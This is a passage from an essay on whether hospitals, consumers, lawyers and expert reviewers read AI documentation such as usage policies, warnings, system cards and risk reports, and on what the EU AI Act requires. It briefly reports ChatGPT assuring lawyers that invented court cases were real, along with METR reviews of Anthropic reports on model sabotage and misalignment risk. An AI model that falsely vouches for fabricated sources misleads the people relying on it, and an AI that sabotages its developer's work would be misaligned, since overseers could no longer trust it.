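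This distinction is hard to maintain. ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after health care providers objected. According to Gayed, providers feared they would have to verify for themselves that the features existed. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract. A small hospital has the same problem with a predictive tool. It can't find out which patients' data a company used to train the tool unless the company tells it, and it has little power to demand an answer.

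### How hospitals can judge a tool without the attributes

Many hospitals seem to want more help with AI than they have. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported in June that the health care sector had asked HHS for support with governance and evaluating AI tools. By then, hospitals had been able to see source attributes for almost 18 months. Some may have read them and found them insufficient, while others may never have looked, and the request is consistent with either.

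After 28 December, a hospital that wants the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to put the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again whenever the developer updates a model. A hospital's AI committee could request the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the tool's performance against them. A large hospital system with its own lawyers and data scientists can still do this through a contract.

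The second of those uses requires more than a document. Nonalgorithmic illustrates this with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%.

The pilot's software is a different kind of product from a health record, so its results are not evidence about source attributes. But a list of facts about training and validation would not have included the 58% figure, which depends on what happened after the tool was in use. A hospital can act fully on a developer's claims only if it also records how often its own staff override the tool.

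Source attributes have advantages over the documents that most other deployers encounter. A sepsis alert does one job, the government fixed the list of what its developer had to disclose, and staff could find that information in software they already had open. A system card for a general-purpose model has none of these advantages. If hospital staff had clearly ignored the attributes, that would have been a bad sign for longer documents on a developer's website.

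ONC's evidence does not establish that they did. It is mainly a report that clinicians were too busy to read during care, and clinicians usually have no say in which tool the hospital buys. A software engineer comparing two models is more like the hospital's procurement team, because reading about the models is part of the job. Nobody in the dispute over HTI-5 produced figures for how often procurement teams opened the attributes or how many purchases the attributes changed.

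## Do end users read usage policies and heed warnings?

Someone who signs up for a chatbot at home can usually skip the documents with one click, unlike a hospital's procurement team. Researchers ran experiments on whether people open such documents at sign-up long before chatbots became popular. Court cases over invented citations are better evidence of whether people act on warnings.

### Experiments with online terms

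Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network they had invented. According to Jeff Sovern, who described the study on a consumer law blog, the participants were undergraduates in a communications class. A "quick join" option let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% chose that option.

The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the privacy policy, which would take about half an hour to read at normal speed. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, enough to read about 210 words.

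The researchers had put absurd clauses in the terms, including one in which users agreed to hand over their first-born child to the network. Fortune (2016) reported that 98% of participants missed these clauses.

Students joining a social network are not typical of everyone who accepts terms online, but Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found much the same in a later study. According to YFile, a news site at York University in Canada, 77.6% of participants accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Those who opened the documents spent about 70 seconds on the privacy policy and 81 seconds on the terms. This time the terms included a clause requiring users to give up a kidney, and 83.4% of participants accepted them. Participants said they were interested in protecting their privacy, but they found the policies long and complicated and wanted to join quickly, which fits production bias.

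In the first study, people who reported more information overload were less likely to read the terms, probably because of what similar documents had led them to expect.

Their reluctance is easy to defend. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor (2008) calculated how long it would take to read the privacy policy of every website a person visits. They used the policies of the 75 most popular sites and a speed of 250 words a minute, which gave an average of 10 minutes per policy. ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?* reports their estimate that an average American visited 1,462 sites a year. The total is then

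1,462 × 10 ÷ 60 = 244 hours a year

or about 40 minutes a day. Cranor reads privacy policies for a living, and told Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, that even she did not spend 244 hours a year on them.

A single service's documents can also take a long time to read. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, found that the terms and privacy policy together took at least an hour to read for 57 of 70 digital services, and at least two hours for 34.

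These calculations apply less well to AI usage policies, because most people use a few chatbots at most and would have only a few policies to read, not 1,462.

### The current rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The leading companies' usage policies are much shorter than most online terms. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to online terms, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years old. The reading times below assume six characters a word and 250 words a minute, the same rates used for the system cards.

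| Policy | Approximate length in characters | Approximate length in words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3,100 | 520 | 2 minutes |
| OpenAI, including its change log | 12,300 | 2,050 | 8 minutes |
| Anthropic | 31,200 | 5,200 | 21 minutes |

In 51 seconds, the time NameDrop's users spent on its terms, a person would read about 40% of Google's usage policy, 10% of OpenAI's and 4% of Anthropic's. Google's policy is short enough that length alone is not a good reason to skip it.

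People can accept all these rules without seeing them. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), anyone who accesses Claude agrees to the terms, which include the usage policy. Programmers who connect software to Gemini likewise agree to Google's policy by using the connection, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring* page. Anthropic asks people to review its policy carefully before using its products, but they have to follow a link to read it.

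Companies also revise these policies. OpenAI's change log has 14 entries since February 2021, and someone who last read the policy in January 2024 has missed three updates. OpenAI published the latest version 30 days before it took effect and offers a form for people who want to hear about changes. It also posted a summary, *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, which regular users can read in under a minute. Anthropic promises in its *Trust & Compliance Center* to send an email when it updates its policy. The form and the email help people find a new version but don't ensure that they open it.

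### Rules for end users and rules for deployers

Anthropic's policy covers anyone who submits input to its products, including people who use another company's software built on Claude. So the technicians whose employer rents Claude through Amazon are also "users" under the policy.

Deployers have extra duties in areas such as medicine, law, credit, housing and employment. They must have a qualified person review an AI recommendation before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and they must tell the recipient that AI helped produce it. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, either at the start of each chat or in the product's interface.

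The company does not have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model. A tenant who learns only that "AI" recommended rejecting a rental application therefore does not know which developer's website to search for documentation.

OpenAI puts its rules for end users and deployers in a single list. The bans on harassment and academic dishonesty could apply to anyone, but the requirement to get OpenAI's prior approval applies only to companies that resell direct access to its models. For other rules, it is harder to tell who is covered. In October 2025, according to the law firm Baker Donelson, the policy banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was involved. A reader could have wondered whether asking ChatGPT about a rash was against the rules. The current version addresses people who build or offer tools that give such advice to others, which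 makes the duty clearer for both end users and deployers.

Google's policy includes little that is specific to deployers. It forbids automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas such as employment or health care unless a human supervises them, but does not describe how the supervision should work.

Most end users lose little by not reading usage policies. They already know that fraud and threats are wrong, and the companies enforce many of the rules through refusals and account bans. Reading the policies matters more when a user could break a rule by accident. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning, so a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to draft a leaflet for a council candidate may be breaking the rules. Anthropic and Google prohibit deceptive election content but do not ban campaigning in general, a difference the volunteer could not work out from common sense.

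The NameDrop experiments are only indirect evidence about people who sign up for chatbots. A direct test would show chatbot users a list of permitted and prohibited uses and ask which are prohibited. It would need a comparison group of people who had never used the product, because many answers are easy to guess. For example, people could guess that fraud is prohibited without opening the policy, so correct answers about political leaflets would be better evidence that they had read it.

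Reading usage policies would not teach end users much about errors either, because the policies mostly contain rules about conduct, although Anthropic does ask people to report output that seems inaccurate. To learn the product's limits, end users have to rely on the model card or on warnings in the product.

### Warnings inside the product

Many chatbots display a line near the text box saying that AI can make mistakes. Users don't have to find or open this warning, as they would a separate document. It can still fail if they stop noticing it, don't understand what kind of mistake it means, or do nothing about it.

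People stop noticing warnings partly because of habituation, the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps appearing without consequence. A person who opens a chatbot ten times a day sees the same warning more than 3,000 times a year, usually beside an answer that seems fine, and gradually learns to ignore it.

A warning that never changes also doesn't help users decide which answers to check, even if they read it every time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong and every answer carries the same warning. A user who checks 100 answers at random will find two errors on average. If the product instead marked 100 doubtful answers, and these contained half the errors, checking those 100 would find ten. Users would also take longer to start ignoring the warning, because it would appear less often and be right more often. Marking only doubtful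 answers requires software that can identify them.

A general warning might still do some good by making people more cautious overall. The usual reasoning is that a warning lowers trust, and that people who trust a system less will check it more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) questions the second step, arguing that the idea comes from studies of people who accept or reject a single recommendation, often with no way to check it at the time. Chatbot users can rephrase the question, ask for the reasoning or look up a fact elsewhere in seconds. They may check routinely even while trusting the chatbot, so a change in trust need not produce an equal change in checking.

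*Verification Without Distrust* cites earlier work on software that advises clinicians, in which fuller explanations could increase trust and lead people to rely on the system too much. Replacing a one-line warning with a paragraph about how the model works would therefore not necessarily make people more careful.

Checking does not always catch a chatbot's errors. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87% used at least one tool, many still relied too much on the chatbot. Some checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again.

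Visiting more web pages from other sources did not predict more accurate answers. The researchers attribute this partly to anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences how they judge later information. Participants mainly looked for agreement between sources, and even those with little trust in the chatbot let its answer shape how they checked.

The experiment studied the chatbot's warmth and its users' characteristics, not the effect of a warning line, but it is relevant to the last step, acting on the warning. A warning that persuades everyone to check will prevent fewer mistakes than its designers expect if people check in the wrong place. To test the warning itself, researchers would have to show it to some people and not others, then count the errors each group accepted. Asking participants whether they remembered the warning would measure only whether they had noticed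 it.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Lawyers who use chatbots are a useful test of whether people heed warnings, because courts record what the lawyers did and often ask them why. Lawyers usually cite earlier decisions to support their client's case, and a chatbot can invent such a decision, with a plausible name, date and quotations.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two New York lawyers and their firm in June 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca for a personal injury. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, his lawyer Steven Schwartz needed federal cases to respond. Schwartz's firm had a limited research subscription, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. Schwartz used ChatGPT, and the resulting brief cited at least six decisions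 that did not exist.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca did not withdraw the brief. When the court ordered them to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel called the legal analysis in one excerpt, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". It began as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

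Schwartz testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up a case. He admitted that he had looked for the full *Varghese* decision, failed to find it, and told himself that it might be unpublished or difficult to access. Castel could not establish whether Schwartz searched before the first brief or only before the later submission, but in either case Schwartz did not disclose the result.

*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, an encyclopedia article on the case, adds that ChatGPT had assured the lawyers that the decisions were real and available in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main legal databases. Specific assurances like this one can weaken the effect of a general warning about mistakes.

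### The number of cases

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026. He had identified 1,455 by mid-May. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800. Most of the others involve people representing themselves.

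The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits inventions that nobody noticed or no judge mentioned. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain, a separate tracker reached 100 cases on 28 October, including suspected ones (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

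The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth, though he may still find more decisions from recent months. Over the same period, AI has become common in legal work. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties. Charlotin does not think there are many cases relative to that much use.

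He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, a lawyer who ignores every warning is less likely to cite a made-up case than in 2023, because the tools invent fewer of them. The falling count is therefore poor evidence that lawyers have become more careful.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. Anyone can look up a case to check that it exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. Lawyers cannot learn which kind of error to look for from a line about possible mistakes.

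### Lawyers who did not know and lawyers who did not check

In September 2025, the technology news site 404 Media published *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a selection of lawyers' explanations drawn from court records in dozens of cases.

A California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000 said he had been unaware that AI often invents legal sources. A lawyer in New York had "no idea" that such tools could fabricate cases. A Louisiana lawyer thought she had checked her citations in Westlaw's ordinary database, but she had used a Westlaw product that includes AI.

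A lawyer in Washington, DC, told the court, "I failed to heed the warning provided by Lexis." After 20 years with Westlaw, the lawyer had switched to an AI tool from Lexis the previous summer and had never had a problem with it. Habituation would predict that a user ignores a warning after months of good results, but haste could have had the same effect.

Lawyers in Michigan knew that AI text could be wrong and had a procedure for checking it. They said that their internet connection failed on the night of a deadline, while they were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits, and that they missed incorrect AI text in five places.

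Lawyers most often blamed an assistant. Several had signed documents drafted by a paralegal, clerk or hired lawyer and had not checked the cases cited. LoDuca had done the same in *Mata*. He signed Schwartz's brief because Schwartz could not practise in that court, and read it only for style because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. He did not use ChatGPT himself, so a warning on its screen could not have reached him. Many people who rely on a model's output likewise receive it in an ordinary document, without the warning.

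These explanations come from an unrepresentative group of lawyers who use AI. Lawyers who noticed a warning and checked their citations never had to explain themselves to a judge, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings work. The lawyers who did have to explain themselves were also trying to limit their punishment, which gave them a reason to plead ignorance or blame someone else.

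Ignorance has become a less convincing explanation since 2023. A law librarian said in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that she was surprised lawyers were still doing this after so much news coverage. Riana Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and AI training courses. These reached lawyers through the profession's own channels, which should be more effective than a warning beneath a chatbot's text box.

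Lawyers also did not need to know anything about AI to avoid the mistake. They were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings before chatbots existed, and a lawyer who looked up and read every cited case would have caught the invented ones. For most who made the mistake, neglecting a duty they already knew about mattered more than not being told about the product.

Schwartz's case is a partial exception. He looked up *Varghese* and couldn't find it, but he misread that result because he believed ChatGPT could not have invented the case. If he had known that it could, the empty search would have been a strong sign of a fake. Castel did not excuse him for this. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them.

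The same reasoning does not apply to people who represent themselves, who account for most of the cases. They may not know how to look up a decision, and many use AI because they cannot get a lawyer. Free tools such as the Citation Lookup that Hicks describes can confirm whether a case exists, but someone who does not know that chatbots can invent cases has no reason to use them. Charlotin's database records which tool each person used and what it invented, where known, but not whether the person had seen a warning.

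## Can a document protect people who never read it?

Few people read the terms they accept, but those who don't could still benefit if someone else does. A large customer, a reporter or an outside evaluator may study a system card, and the developer may build a safer product or write a more honest card because it expects them to. For example, hospital purchasing and safety staff could protect patients by reading a tool's documentation and rejecting a bad tool, even if no nurse reads it. This is the strongest defence of a 200-page document, because the document needs only a few readers who understand it and can act on what they find.

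### A few careful buyers

Economists use the term "informed minority" for buyers who read and whose choices pressure a seller in ways that also protect buyers who don't. The idea began with Salop and Stiglitz, who argued in 1977 that shoppers who compare prices also keep them down for people who don't. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, extended the argument to contract terms. US courts and legislatures were then setting terms or requiring disclosure because they considered consumers poorly informed. Schwartz and Wilde argued that poor information alone did not justify this.

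Suppose 1,000 people want a program that sells for $100 and costs nothing to copy. The seller can include a year of free support, which costs $20 per customer. People who read the contract refuse to buy without the support, and everyone else buys either way.

| Buyers who read the contract | Profit with support | Profit without support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| 200 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
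| 300 | $80,000 | $70,000 |

With 100 readers, the seller does better by leaving out the support and losing them. With 300, it does better by including the support, and the 700 people who never opened the contract get it too. In general, better terms pay for themselves if

r × d ≥ k ÷ m

where r is the share of buyers who read, d is the share of those readers who would walk away from the worse terms, k is the extra cost per customer of the better terms and m is the profit per customer under the worse ones. Here k ÷ m is 20%. If only half the readers would walk away, 40% of buyers would have to read.

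The argument requires that buyers can choose among competing sellers, that readers and non-readers want similar things, and that sellers cannot tell the two groups apart. Otherwise, a seller could offer good terms only to the readers. In Schwartz and Wilde's illustrations, between a fifth and a third of buyers had to be informed. They expected that if very few buyers were informed, the market would move towards the prices or terms that a monopolist would set.

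### How many shoppers opened the licence

Judges and legal scholars relied on the informed minority for decades without much evidence that it existed. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) looked for it among people shopping for software. They used a research company's records of every web page visited by US households that had agreed to be tracked. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited at least one of 66 software companies' websites. All 66 companies posted their licences online, and none made buyers accept one at checkout, so anyone who opened a licence did so by choice or by accident.

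The researchers counted someone as a shopper if the person viewed at least five pages of a company's site during the month. Shoppers opened a licence in 49 of 40,697 cases (0.12%), and people who began to pay did so in 6 of 3,534 (0.17%). The median time spent on an opened licence was 29 seconds, enough to read about 120 words, while the licences for paid software averaged 2,277 words.

Bakos and colleagues estimated how many readers the theory required by looking at the price of maintenance and support, one of the more expensive things a licence can promise. They put the cost at around 20% of the product's price, so about 20% of buyers would have had to read the licence, some 200 times the share who opened one. If only one buyer in a thousand read it, those readers could secure only improvements that cost the seller less than 10 cents on a $100 product.

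Shoppers could also have learned about the terms from someone who had read them. The researchers checked visits to 25 popular sites for consumer advice, reviews or technology news. In 148,552 shopping sessions, only three people opened a page with information about licences. The published version, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), covers a somewhat larger sample of 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies.

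The results are strong evidence that shoppers did not open licences, but they do not prove that the licences were unfair. In an earlier study of 647 software licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that almost all were harsher on buyers than the law's default rules, but many were less harsh than the law allowed. Something other than readers must have restrained those sellers, and Bakos and colleagues suggest it may have been concern for their reputation. Shoppers were more likely to open the licence of a small company or of a free program, which fits the idea that they trusted well-known companies to treat them decently.

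### Large customers, evaluators and rivals

The median price of the paid products in that study was $64. AI developers also sell to companies that spend far more and can afford to have someone read the card. In that market, how much business the readers bring matters more than how many there are. If one bank provides 5% of a developer's profit, its threat to leave matters as much as the same threat from 5% of all customers.

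Improving a model can also cost less per customer than improving a contract, because much of the cost of retraining comes only once, while a term such as free support costs money for every buyer. For a developer that makes $1 billion in profit from a model, a $10 million fix pays for itself if it keeps customers who account for 1% of that profit. It is therefore more plausible that an informed minority protects other customers in AI than in the software market of 2007, although the household data can't show whether corporate customers read system cards.

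The other conditions are harder to meet. A developer usually knows who its large customers are and can settle a bank's complaint in a private contract without changing the public product. Anthropic already varies its safeguards by customer, as with Mythos and Fable.

Large customers may also want different things from everyone else. Clayton Gillette, a legal scholar whom Bakos and colleagues cite, considered this the hardest problem in relying on some buyers to represent others. A bank may insist that its data stay confidential and that the model work reliably with spreadsheets. It has much less reason to study how the model talks to a distressed teenager, so its contract will probably not improve those conversations.

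The theory also doesn't cover people who aren't customers. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. A customer who reads about that risk in a system card loses nothing by continuing to buy, so bystanders could be left unprotected even if every customer read the card carefully.

Evaluators, journalists and rival laboratories can take up such risks. They put pressure on a developer by damaging its reputation or giving a regulator or legislator a reason to step in, rather than by refusing to buy. Their influence depends less on how many of them read the document than on whether they can show that something in it is wrong.

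### Claims that outsiders can check

Once a company has put a claim in writing, other people can compare it with the evidence and hold the company to it. Anthropic's risk reports are a good test of this argument. They cover the catastrophic risks of several models and are separate from each model's system card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, so hardly any ordinary users of Claude will have read it.

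One of its subjects was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since a company whose models improve one another quickly could develop dangerous abilities before it was ready for them. The report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just under 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

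METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that calling the speed-up roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's private central estimate, but it left out the company's view that the true figure might be above two.

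To find this gap, METR needed the private version of the document, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. The sentence Anthropic published was still useful because it gave METR a definite claim to compare with that evidence.

News of METR's findings reached people who would never open either document. The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) appeared the same day, including on a San Diego television station's website. Its one-sentence summary was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own finding was about well-specified tasks, and a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as three would not have surprised its staff.

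In two earlier cases, METR's review led to a revised document. In one, METR reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and Anthropic sent it a new version on 3 March. In its published review, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match.

The second case concerned the February risk report. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites the group's earlier research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also objects that the argument overlooked the danger that research could speed up greatly before AI could do all of it.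 METR wrote this second review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Rewriting an argument is a smaller step than changing a policy, but it is a direct result of someone reading the document.

### A gap in the bioweapon filters

Reporters and bloggers also read the August report, without access to the private version. The day after its release, a security specialist published a guide for colleagues who did not have "186 pages of free time". The post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted the changes, including an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

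Most news coverage had led with Anthropic raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was that the bioweapon filters had not run on Anthropic's exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. That disclosure is in the report's fourth section, which starts more than 80 pages in.

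Anthropic had disclosed the gap itself. These readers noticed the disclosure, which others had missed, and told people who would not have looked for it. The episode also suggests that even professionals can miss an important fact in a long document.

Disclosure came too late to prevent the 133 million exchanges. It could still help if embarrassment leads the company to check its other filters, or if a rival reads the passage and finds a similar gap of its own. Mowshowitz had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind after this one. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His praise depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check from the public report alone.

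All these examples concern catastrophic risks. A better estimate of Anthropic's research speed doesn't directly help a technician who wants to know how often Claude invents a laboratory value. Expert readers could check the pages on ordinary errors in the same way, but a reviewer with limited time has good reason to start with the dangers that could kill the most people.

### The case against mandated disclosure

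The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are the best-known critics of the belief that publishing information protects people. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and a later book, they examined laws that try to improve people's decisions by requiring others to give them information, as in loan documents, medical consent forms and privacy policies. Ben-Shahar (2014) concluded that such regulation "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

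Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) trace the failure of mandated disclosure to all three parties. Lawmakers find disclosure rules politically attractive because they look like action and cost the government little. The companies that must disclose have weak incentives to do it well. Recipients often can't use the information, even if they try. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure can harm the people it was meant to serve. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urge policymakers to work out which problems need regulation and then what kind of response would help.

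Applied to AI, their case would be that a government which requires a 200-page model card may feel it has dealt with a danger that the card only describes. Requiring a company to run its bioweapon filters on all traffic would protect people more directly than requiring it to report when the filters were off.

Other scholars think Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case against mandatory disclosure goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that they ignore many situations where it seems to work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, treats how best to design disclosure as an unanswered research question. Neither reply settles whether AI documents are among the disclosures that work.

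A more specific reply is that a system card has a different purpose from a loan document. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it informs ordinary people and improves their decisions. A borrower has to understand the loan personally, but METR can examine a developer's claim on behalf of millions of people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's point that recipients lack the time or skill to understand disclosures is therefore much weaker for expert readers. It still applies to usage policies, which each user has to follow.

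Their point about the companies' incentives applies to both. Anthropic wrote the sentence that METR criticised and decided which figures the public could see, and even a skilled outsider cannot check a number the company withholds.

In a later paper, *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, Schwartz and Ian Ayres abandon the ideal that consumers have a duty to read the whole contract. Under their proposal, a seller could enforce an unfavourable, unexpected term only if it appeared in a standard warning box. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning might belong in such a box, but its ban on fraud would not, since users would expect it.

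### Less time and less evidence

Expert scrutiny could also become less effective. As AI speeds up research, companies may release models faster than outsiders can review the documents. They may also keep more of the evidence secret because it would be useful to competitors. And as the real risks grow, companies have a stronger motive to understate them, because an honest report is more likely to lead a government to slow them down.

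Reviews are already arriving late. METR published its review of the August report 83 days after the report and nearly four months after 15 July, the date the conclusions applied to. In the meantime, Anthropic had published the card for Fable 5.1, and four days after the review it released Fable 5.2. The review of the February report came out in May. By then Anthropic had published a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the February report did not cover.

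Outsiders also see less evidence than they would like. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to its November review, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". Rival laboratories have the skill to spot a weak claim and a motive to publicise it, but developers have a reason to publish less when rivals are among their readers.

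According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". After the redactions, even experts outside METR and Anthropic who read the risk report had to rely on someone else, as people who never read it always had.

The value of that reliance depends on the terms evaluators work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, if a company can veto reviews, the public can't tell whether the published ones are typical. The terms for the November reports were better, because METR could reveal that Anthropic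 had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Another remedy is to show the withheld evidence to a body that is not a competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would no longer have to rely on a redacted document, but the public still would.

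Scrutiny may also increase, because higher stakes give governments and reporters more reason to read the documents, and AI can help reviewers rerun tests or search thousands of transcripts for problems. Some company leaders welcome the attention, at least in principle. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the public benefits from people "whose job is to scrutinize the actions of frontier AI companies".

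Close reading can discourage companies from disclosing problems. A company that admits to an eleven-month gap in its filters gets bad headlines, which it could have avoided by never looking for the gap or by keeping quiet about it. Reviewers can reduce this disincentive by asking other companies the same question. Someone who reads about the contractor chats in Anthropic's report could ask OpenAI and Google whether their filters cover contractors, and publish the answers or the refusals.

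## What does the law assume deployers and users will read?

METR and other expert readers study a developer's documents by choice. Some laws try to make reading them part of a company's job. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies to hand over certain information and requires the organisations that receive it to follow it. US courts usually deal with warnings after an injury, and often presume that people read them. Neither approach depends on evidence that people read the information or warnings they are given.

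### The EU AI Act's chain of documents

The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most strictly. These include AI used in hiring or lending and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system in its own work, which is narrower than what AI companies usually mean by the word. A software firm that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model and sells it is therefore a provider, and the hospital that buys the tool is the deployer.

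The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to come with instructions for use that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information". The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable misuse that could endanger people, and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they also report performance for particular groups of people. Much of this matches the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, add that the information should help deployers choose a system as well as use it.

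"Concise" and "complete" can conflict, as they did in software manuals. The Act sets no page limit and lets the provider choose the format, whereas the US rule on hospital software, which ends this month, put the information inside the software. Article 13 also requires the system's own operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, a requirement that does not depend on a document.

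*Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to its instructions. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system based on the instructions. If they have reason to think that following the instructions could still put people at risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

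A deployer can hardly do what Article 26 requires unless somebody reads the instructions, but the article doesn't require proof that anyone did. A deployer that ignores the instructions risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the maximum is the higher of the two. A regulator may discover the failure only after an accident or a complaint.

Some deployers may not realise that they have anything to read. An adviser who helps companies prepare for the Act wrote for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that many deployers see providers' long list of duties and conclude that the hard part is the vendor's job. This is one practitioner's impression of a group of clients, but it suggests that deployers can miss their legal duties, just as they can leave a manual unread.

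Article 53 of the Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that intend to build the models into their own systems "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Annex XII sets the minimum contents of this information, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, licence, and the format and maximum size of its inputs. The annex does not specifically mention test results or known failures, so a company that wants them has to rely on the general wording of Article 53.

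Requiring developers to include the usage policy could help deployers find it, since most cards for popular models on Hugging Face don't mention one. But Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from this duty unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risks, so the requirement may not apply to many of those models.

These documents are not intended for end users. When an employer uses a high-risk system to help decide whom to hire, Article 26 requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The employer does not have to give them the instructions, so a rejected applicant may never learn how accurate the system is.

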